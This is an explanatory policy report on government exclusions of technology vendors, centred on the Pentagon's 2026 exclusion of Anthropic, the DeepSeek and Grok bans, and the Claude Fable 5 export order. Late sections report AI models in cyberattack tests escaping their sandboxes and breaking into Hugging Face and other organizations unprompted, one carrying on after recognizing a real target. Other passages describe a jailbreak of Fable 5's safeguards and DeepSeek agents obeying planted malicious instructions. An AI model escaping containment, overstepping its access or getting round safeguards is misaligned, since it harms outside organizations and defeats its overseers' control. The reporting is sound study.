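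Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in unusual detail. Within days, the Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said publicly that they had no reason to doubt the denials. In December, Supermicro said an outside investigator had tested its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips it described. The US government did not publicly exclude Supermicro.

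On December 17, 2015, the Californian company Juniper Networks announced that it had found two pieces of unauthorized code in the software of its NetScreen firewalls, which many large organizations used to protect their networks. One let anyone who knew a hidden password log in as an administrator. The other, which had been in the product since 2012, let an eavesdropper with the right secret number decrypt private traffic. Outside researchers found the hidden password within days and confirmed how the second backdoor worked.

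Juniper released a repair on the day of its announcement, and the government did not publicly exclude the company. A House committee asked agencies whether they had used the affected products and how quickly they had fixed them. Juniper never publicly identified the intruder, and in 2020 Senator Wyden and other members of Congress were still asking for the results of its investigation. CISA did not add the password flaw to its catalog until October 2025, almost ten years after the disclosure.

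Officials treated both companies leniently, for different reasons. In Supermicro's case, they had little evidence that anything had happened. Suppose a buyer thinks an accusation has a one in ten chance of being true. In the earlier example, the estimate for the first vendor would be 0.6 if the accusation is true and 0.4 if the year was uneventful, so the combined estimate is 0.42, lower than before the accusation. An accusation this unlikely adds little reason to exclude a vendor, but a careful buyer would still inspect some boards because a hidden chip would do more damage than an ordinary breach.

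Juniper's products contained backdoors for three years, which reflected badly on its controls. But Juniper found the code in its own review, disclosed it and repaired it. Excluding the company would have discouraged other vendors from looking for backdoors in their own products. A better reason for concern was the lack of a public account of how the code got in, which agencies could have required as a condition of new contracts.

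The accusation did much more immediate damage in the market than in government. Kuran and Sunstein's theory suggests why it didn't spread among officials. Two security agencies publicly sided with the companies, so a cautious buyer had no reason to assume that someone else had seen proof. By contrast, six intelligence chiefs said they would not use Kaspersky's software.

### Reasons to act before there is proof

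A reaction can look excessive to outsiders because officials have evidence they can't publish. Duke relied partly on classified information about Kaspersky. Some of the secret evidence about Huawei may have come out later. *US Ban on Huawei*, by the security company ReliaQuest, describes reporting that Australian intelligence officials had detected a sophisticated intrusion into an Australian telecoms network, and treats it as key evidence behind American suspicions. Bloomberg, which broke that story in December 2021, traced the intrusion to a Huawei software update in 2012. Huawei denied it. If the report is right, American officials had a much stronger case in 2012 than they could make in public. But officials with weak evidence can also claim to have strong evidence they can't publish, so the claim deserves more trust when a judge or an independent reviewer has examined the evidence.

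Hostile ownership is the strongest reason to ignore a vendor's clean record, since a state can save its access for a crisis. The Cipher Brief's *Kaspersky Ban Shows What Can Happen When Antivirus Goes Bad*, an opinion article, points out that the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's antivirus without criticizing its quality. The article calls the product "back doored", which goes beyond the public evidence. Corrigan (2024), testifying to a congressional commission on China, cited evidence that the Chinese Communist Party had used Chinese-made technology for intelligence work abroad. This suggests the danger is real, but it doesn't show how likely any particular company is to take part. The Cipher Brief article adds that capable attackers will try to hack other security products to get the same access, so a ban removes one route and makes the remaining vendors more attractive targets.

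Deterrence could justify a reaction that costs more than it saves by preventing incidents at the vendor itself. If excluding one company led ten others to have 0.01 fewer incidents each per year, the government would save another $100 million over five years, at $200 million per incident. Deterrence works only if other vendors can avoid exclusion by behaving better. A ban for fraud or neglected security might therefore deter them, but an honest Russian company could do little to avoid a ban for being Russian. Harsh treatment may also discourage vendors from reporting breaches, as the USIS case suggests.

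Some harms are large enough to justify acting before they happen. If a hostile state has a one in a thousand chance each year of shutting down phone networks during a war, and the damage would be $100 billion, the expected loss over five years is $500 million. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly about Kaspersky. But nobody can observe such a small probability, and the estimate depends heavily on it. At one in ten thousand, the expected loss falls to $50 million.

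The argument also applies to vendors that governments trust. An intruder who controlled CrowdStrike's updates could do far more damage than the company did by accident. Officials who accept the argument against a Russian antivirus company therefore have reason to ask how many agencies should depend on a single American vendor.

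## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, in March 2026 after a dispute over a contract term. Kaspersky had lost its federal business over a fear of foreign control, and USIS had lost its contracts after a fraud case and a breach, but Anthropic had no comparable incident, and its models were working. To exclude the company, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it under two statutes at once. By the end of September, one federal court had struck down the first designation as unlawful retaliation and another had upheld the second.

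### The disputed term

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) and the Pentagon authorized Claude for use with highly sensitive unclassified data, and in July the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. In August GSA agreed to make Claude available to all three branches of government.

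National security customers had looser terms than commercial ones and could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The contract still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that fire without human involvement. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the military used the model.

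In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not add its own limits to those in the law. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

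The two sides argued in public. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the designation implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and use of the act implied that it was essential to it. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

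### The announcements and the paperwork

In a social media post at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

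The same day, GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to AI models, and announced that it stood with the president. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the State Department told staff in an internal message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Over the following days, the Treasury, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs departments took similar steps.

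The legal findings came later. On March 2, the next business day, Michael wrote a four-page memo giving the reasons for a designation. On March 3 Hegseth made his formal determination under both section 3252, which covers national security systems, and section 4713, a broader 2018 law. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that it received the notice on March 4 but did not receive the determination until March 19, ten days after it sued. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the ban to defense contractors.

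Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation if it thought the military had crossed the company's red lines. He wrote that insisting on its terms had made the company a greater risk, and that its hostility "through the press" had increased that risk further. But negotiations continued, and on the morning of March 4 he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

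### How long the military kept using Claude

The United States went to war with Iran the weekend after the announcements, while the military was phasing out Claude. In its emergency motion to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic pointed to the contradiction between barring contractors from using Claude and requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. He said such use would not have violated the company's two restrictions.

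In April Anthropic announced a newer model, Mythos, offered it to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity, and briefed officials at several agencies. Lin's order cites news reports that NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using it. Adopting a new product from a vendor the buyer considers a saboteur is harder to explain than keeping a distrusted product until a replacement is ready, as rural phone companies did with Huawei equipment. It would make more sense if no other vendor sold anything as good.

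The 180 days ran out at the start of September. By early October the Pentagon had said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". It had also removed them from the Maven Smart System, a military data analysis program made by the contractor Palantir.

### The California rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under section 4713. The suit before Lin in San Francisco covered Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. On March 26 she issued a preliminary injunction against all three, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means. The government appealed but did not seek an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

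On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. In his post, Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and in his memo, Michael had counted the company's statements to the press as part of the risk. Anthropic had kept its restrictions for two years while passing security reviews and receiving praise. No record of a supply chain concern existed until the dispute became public.

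The government replied that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused the term without speaking publicly. This objection has some force, because Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract and he did not ask Amodei to stop talking. He would presumably have dropped the threat if the company had signed. Lin answered that the negotiations and the punishment were separate, since Michael was still close to a deal after the designation. She also pointed to the government's argument in court that Anthropic might secretly tamper with its models whatever the contract said. If the government did fear this, a signed contract would not have reassured it.

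Second, Lin found that Anthropic did not fit section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read the section as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written this one while negotiating the contract. Hegseth sent six congressional committees identical letters that omitted the statute's required discussion of less intrusive measures. The government conceded that no statute allowed his ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic.

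The third finding was that the government should have heard Anthropic before acting, because the main concern in the memo rested on a mistake. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems. The model does not change on its own, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before installing it. On March 17 Michael declared under oath that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from future updates. Anthropic could have corrected the mistake in a letter if the Pentagon had asked first.

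Lin rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, as well as some claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

### The D.C. Circuit

In the other case, three judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, had refused on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while they considered the case. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that they accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm. But they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI in wartime. The D.C. Circuit (2026) agreed to hear the case quickly and asked in its order whether Anthropic could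 affect its models after delivering them.

The two courts' orders were hard for contractors to reconcile. *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* (2026), a note by the law firm Kilpatrick, described a "tension" between them. In practice, the section 4713 exclusion alone let the Pentagon continue removing Claude, whatever happened in California.

At the hearing on May 19, Henderson said she saw no evidence of malice and called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The other two judges were more concerned about the technology. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as worrying that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box".

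The judges ruled for the Pentagon, 2 to 1, on September 25. Much of the case depended on the meaning of "or otherwise manipulate" in Section 4713, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the system in order to deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate its operation. Anthropic argued that because "manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts, it also means something hostile.

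Katsas, writing for the majority, used the neutral dictionary senses of "manipulate" and "deny." According to CCIA, whose members include technology companies and which supported Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On this reading, a vendor that limits what its model will do for the military can be a supply chain risk even if its motives are good. Katsas wrote that the question is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it."

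The majority then found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's use of the urgent procedure.

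Henderson dissented, concluding from the wording and history of the 2018 law that Congress had meant to stop "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. This is a serious objection because almost every software license restricts what the customer may do. The strongest reply is that Congress could have copied the older definition in section 3252 in 2018, but it replaced "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate".

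On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably rehear the case. The full court had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

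### Why the courts disagreed

Both courts could be right about the definitions, because the two statutes are worded differently and a company can fall under "any person" without being an adversary. But the wording does not explain their disagreement about retaliation, where at least one court must be wrong because both were judging the motives of the same officials in the same week.

The courts were reviewing different actions. Lin reviewed a permanent government-wide ban and an order that private companies stop dealing with Anthropic, neither of which had much to do with protecting military computers. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's decision to keep Claude out of its own supply chain. In 2018, that court had compared the Kaspersky ban to a customer taking its business elsewhere. The comparison fits the Pentagon's exclusion fairly well, but not Hegseth's order to contractors.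 Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI vendor.

The courts also differed in how much weight they gave the Pentagon's judgment. The majority in Washington thought that national security assessments called for "more deference", and Hegseth made his assessment while the country was at war. Lin accepted the principle of deference but thought the officials' conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Morse suggests that the majority's approach may not survive a rehearing.

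### The exclusion by the four measures

| Action in 2026 | Who had to comply | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, February 27 | All federal agencies | Blocked by Lin after 27 days |
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | The Pentagon and every company doing business with the military | Blocked by Lin after 27 days |
| Section 3252 designation, March 3 | The Pentagon and contractors, for national security systems | Blocked by Lin after 23 days |
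| Section 4713 designation, March 3 | The Pentagon and its contractors | Upheld in September, rehearing request pending in November |

There was no incident from which to measure the government's reaction time. Agencies began cutting off Claude one day after Amodei's public refusal. Hegseth made his formal determination five days after the refusal and 53 days after his January memo. By either count, the government moved faster than it did against Kaspersky. The haste and the missing steps became part of Lin's case against the designation.

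The exclusion became less severe once the courts became involved. Hegseth's original order barred contractors from all business with Anthropic, which made it harsher in that respect than the section 889 ban on Huawei. The remaining restrictions resemble the 2017 directive against Kaspersky. The Pentagon had to remove an installed product, and contractors had to keep it out of Pentagon work. Notice & Comment, a legal blog, observes that the Pentagon invoked a "rarely used" law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

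The exclusion also affects contractors, because Claude reached the Pentagon largely through their products and each one has to find out where it uses the model. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that does so loses Claude even for commercial work that the exclusion does not cover. Some customers had already begun to leave in March, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Hegseth's "any lawful use" memo applies to every company that sells AI services to the Pentagon, so it is effectively a sector-wide rule.

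The exclusion under section 4713 has no end date, and its first yearly review is due by March 2027. Anthropic has little to fix before then, unlike MCI after its accounting fraud. Anthropic could accept the contract term, but the government told Lin that its fear of hidden changes to the model did not depend on the contract.

### Whether Claude was a supply risk

The Pentagon's best argument, which does not depend on sabotage, is that a commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will carry out any lawful order, and nobody can fully predict a model's behavior by inspecting it. Anthropic trains every new version of Claude. It told the court that dropping its restrictions would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it, so it has a motive to train a future version to refuse some military tasks. Testers might miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances.

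A milder, accidental disruption had already occurred in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its restrictions. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for a military that depends on the vendor.

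Anthropic's best argument is that it put its restrictions in a contract and defended them in public, whereas a saboteur would hide its intentions. Anthropic could not interfere with a model that the Pentagon was already running. The Pentagon decided when to install a new version, so it could have kept the one it had tested. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which a company seeking control over military operations would be unlikely to do.

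The officials' conduct supports Anthropic here. Michael was negotiating a new contract with the company two days after calling it an unacceptable threat, and the government conceded in California that Claude posed no more technical risk than any other "black box" model. Replacing Claude would therefore reduce the risk only if the new vendor was more trustworthy, and the Pentagon's main evidence that Anthropic was less trustworthy than other vendors was the dispute itself.

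There is little public evidence of a sabotage risk, but the Pentagon's worry about depending on a vendor with its own views on military use is reasonable. That worry is a good reason to buy from someone else. Whether it also justified a formal exclusion depends largely on whether one was needed to reach subcontractors. If the Pentagon had only ended its agreement with Anthropic, Claude would have remained in other companies' products, and the ordinary rules against subcontracting with a suspended company exempt most off-the-shelf software. The government made this argument in court, although Michael's memo had not mentioned it. But the Pentagon could have dealt with subcontractors by enforcing the "any lawful use" term in its contracts with the companies that supplied Claude, as Hegseth's January memo already directed.

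## Government reactions to safety failures at AI companies

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic over a contract term while the company's models were working normally. Governments have also responded to AI products that failed or seemed likely to fail. In early 2025, several governments banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from official devices within about two weeks of its release. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly praised Hitler and later produced sexualized images of real people, yet US agencies went on to adopt it.

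In June 2026, a US order over a reported flaw in Anthropic's newest model led to a worldwide shutdown. The following month, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. Officials responded mostly by asking questions and proposing bills.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model on reasoning tasks and cost far less to use. Within a week, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. The company kept users' data on servers in China, under its privacy policy.

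The US Navy told its personnel on January 24 not to use DeepSeek at all. On January 28 Italy's data protection authority gave the company 20 days to explain what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30 the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. On January 31 Taiwan barred public bodies from using DeepSeek, and Texas banned it from state employees' devices. On February 4 Australia's Home Affairs Department directed federal agencies to remove it from all their systems.

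No government published proof that China had misused DeepSeek's data. The argument for banning DeepSeek was the one the United States had used against Kaspersky. DeepSeek did have one security failure in those weeks, which the security firm Wiz reported on January 29. Wiz had found a database of chat histories and secret keys open to anyone on the internet. The report may have hardened opinion, but the Navy had acted five days earlier. The bans also caused almost no disruption, because few agencies had begun to rely on a chatbot that was days old.

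The US government took much longer to restrict DeepSeek across all its agencies. NASA and parts of the Commerce Department blocked it on their own in early 2025. Congress told the Pentagon to remove it in the defense authorization act of December 2025, and Homeland Security didn't issue its order to civilian agencies until October 2026.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, published the first detailed official test of DeepSeek's models on September 30, 2025, eight months after the first bans. It compared them with leading American models. Agents, which are programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself, were on average 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted in their work if they used DeepSeek's most secure model rather than an American one. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, that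 DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

These findings are good reasons to keep DeepSeek out of government work, but governments had already excluded it over concerns about data its app sent to China. CAISI's evaluation did not test those concerns, because it ran downloaded copies of the models on its own servers. An agency that did the same would avoid the data problem but still face the safety problem.

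### Grok

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks for hours on X, which Musk also owns, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and said a faulty update, live for 16 hours, had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts. On July 9, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, but mainly because they insulted President Erdoğan.

Six days after the posts, the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. GSA was more cautious at first. Wired reported that GSA had been about to include xAI in its discount agreements with AI companies but dropped it after the posts. Wired also reported that a GSA official told staff in late August to bring the company back quickly because the White House wanted it. On September 25, 79 days after the posts, GSA announced that each agency could use Grok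 for 18 months for 42 cents.

GSA had not signed the deal with xAI, so it needed no legal power to drop it and no finding to revive it. If Wired's account is right, GSA ended this informal exclusion because of a political instruction. xAI had corrected the update within days, so a buyer might reasonably have returned without that instruction, but GSA has not said publicly what it checked.

A much more harmful failure followed in late December 2025, when users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs and it posted the results on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, roughly a week after the story spread widely in the press, and Malaysia followed a day later. Both countries restored access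 within about three weeks, after X restricted the feature and promised further safeguards. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on January 12, and the European Commission opened one two weeks later.

On the day Ofcom opened its case, Hegseth announced that Grok would join the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform later that month. The two decisions can be reconciled because Ofcom was judging what X let the public do with images, while the Pentagon was buying a model for its own staff to use on its own network. But a debarring official considers a vendor's overall integrity, as GSA did with MCI, and by that standard the image scandal was relevant. Hegseth was instead asking AI vendors that month for an "any lawful use" term, which xAI accepted and Anthropic refused.

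### The export order on Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which the company said could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model, was available only to selected organizations for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests.

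At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer who was testing the service every minute, recorded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that his access ended at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order.

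The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in an order that took effect at once, without giving the company a hearing first. Export controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad, but they can also apply inside the country, because giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models available. The firm warned customers that the order could also cover other companies' tools that pass requests on to Fable 5.

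A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, triggered the shutdown. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models through its own cloud service, so it had less to gain from the shutdown than Lockheed had from Boeing's suspension.

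### How serious the flaw was

The government never published its reasoning in detail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could bypass the safeguards and misuse the models.

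Officials had some reason to be nervous. Only its safeguards separated Fable 5 from the abilities of Mythos 5, the public had been using it for just three days, and one way around the safeguards might lead to others. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behavior. Officials may also have had evidence they could not share.

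Anthropic argued that the reported flaw was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), describes tests of other models on the same tasks. Many weaker models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. Every model tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it said the Amazon technique got into that margin but did not reach anything dangerous. It added that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extremely strong.

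These tests are persuasive about the flaw that Amazon reported, because shutting down one model would reduce the danger very little if an attacker could get the same help from several others. They are weaker evidence about undiscovered flaws, which may have been the government's real worry, but that worry applies to every advanced model. Anthropic argued that if recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow flaw became the general standard, almost all new releases would stop. The company is an interested party, but the government's later conduct is consistent with its view, since the Commerce Department lifted the order once Anthropic had blocked the one technique and made some promises.

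The order also matched the danger poorly because it covered foreign nationals. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal would have kept access, while a foreign engineer repairing her employer's software would have lost it.

Anthropic proposed a more systematic scale for judging such flaws, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on four things: how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. A company that helps write the scale has an interest in the scores, so the scale would be more useful to officials if an independent party did the scoring.

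### What Anthropic agreed to

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. It lifted all the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. In its own list of commitments, Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release, technical staff to help test them, and computing power for joint research.

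Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked ordinary programming requests more often and sent them to the older Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users complained that the product had become worse and that it also restricted basic biology questions.

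The arrangement resembles the administrative agreements that let a suspended contractor sell again under supervision, but it came out of private talks under a law not written for AI models. On August 4, five Democratic senators asked the administration what legal authority it had to demand changes to a model under threat of export controls. Their letter, in Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), also asked how companies could rebut or appeal such an order.

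The effects also reached OpenAI, which limited its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners on June 26 at the government's request and released them more widely in July. An executive order from earlier in June had set up a voluntary system under which companies could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release, and the Fable order gave them more reason to take part.

### The July 2026 intrusions

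On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not yet know whose agent it was, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had carried out the break-in.

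OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards turned down. The test was supposed to run in a sealed environment, but the models found a way out to the internet and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion on their own systems, and OpenAI's security team separately noticed the unusual activity. The incident also affected a customer of a second company, Modal Labs, and OpenAI found that its models had used a small number of accounts on other services. OpenAI called the event unprecedented, shut down the prototype, tightened its controls and brought in outside reviewers.

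The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. It published the results on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing contractor, the test environment was connected to the internet, although the models had been told it was not. The most serious case exposed several hundred rows of a real company's data. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by the time of publication had not noticed the intrusions.

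Anthropic stressed that its models had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had broken out. It considered its case closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That is a fair distinction about how the models got out, but one of Anthropic's three models, Opus 4.7, recognized that it had reached a real company's systems and carried on, in some runs after persuading itself that the company must be part of the exercise. Another was Mythos 5, which the government had taken off the market in June. The third, an internal research model, stopped when it realized that its target was real. As Anthropic acknowledged, three isolated cases are too few to show that newer models behave better.

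### Washington's response

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had received a briefing on the OpenAI incident and was monitoring it, an official told Reuters on July 23 (*White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went to Washington the following week, expecting to meet officials at the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* reports that OpenAI was then seeking the government's approval to release its most powerful model.

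On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems, and to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or, as a last resort, a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train. If an operator offers such a system to others, the bill applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

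In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors presented the AI Kill Switch Act as a response to both the OpenAI incident and the Fable order. But the printed draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced anything. This is John Kingdon's pattern of a ready-made proposal that meets a suitable problem, and it probably explains why the bill leaves out incidents that happen during structured testing. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out that the bill may therefore not cover the event that helped spur it.

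At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. House Democrats, who take control of the chamber in January, had just elected him to their fourth-highest post, which improves the bill's prospects in 2027 if it fails this year.

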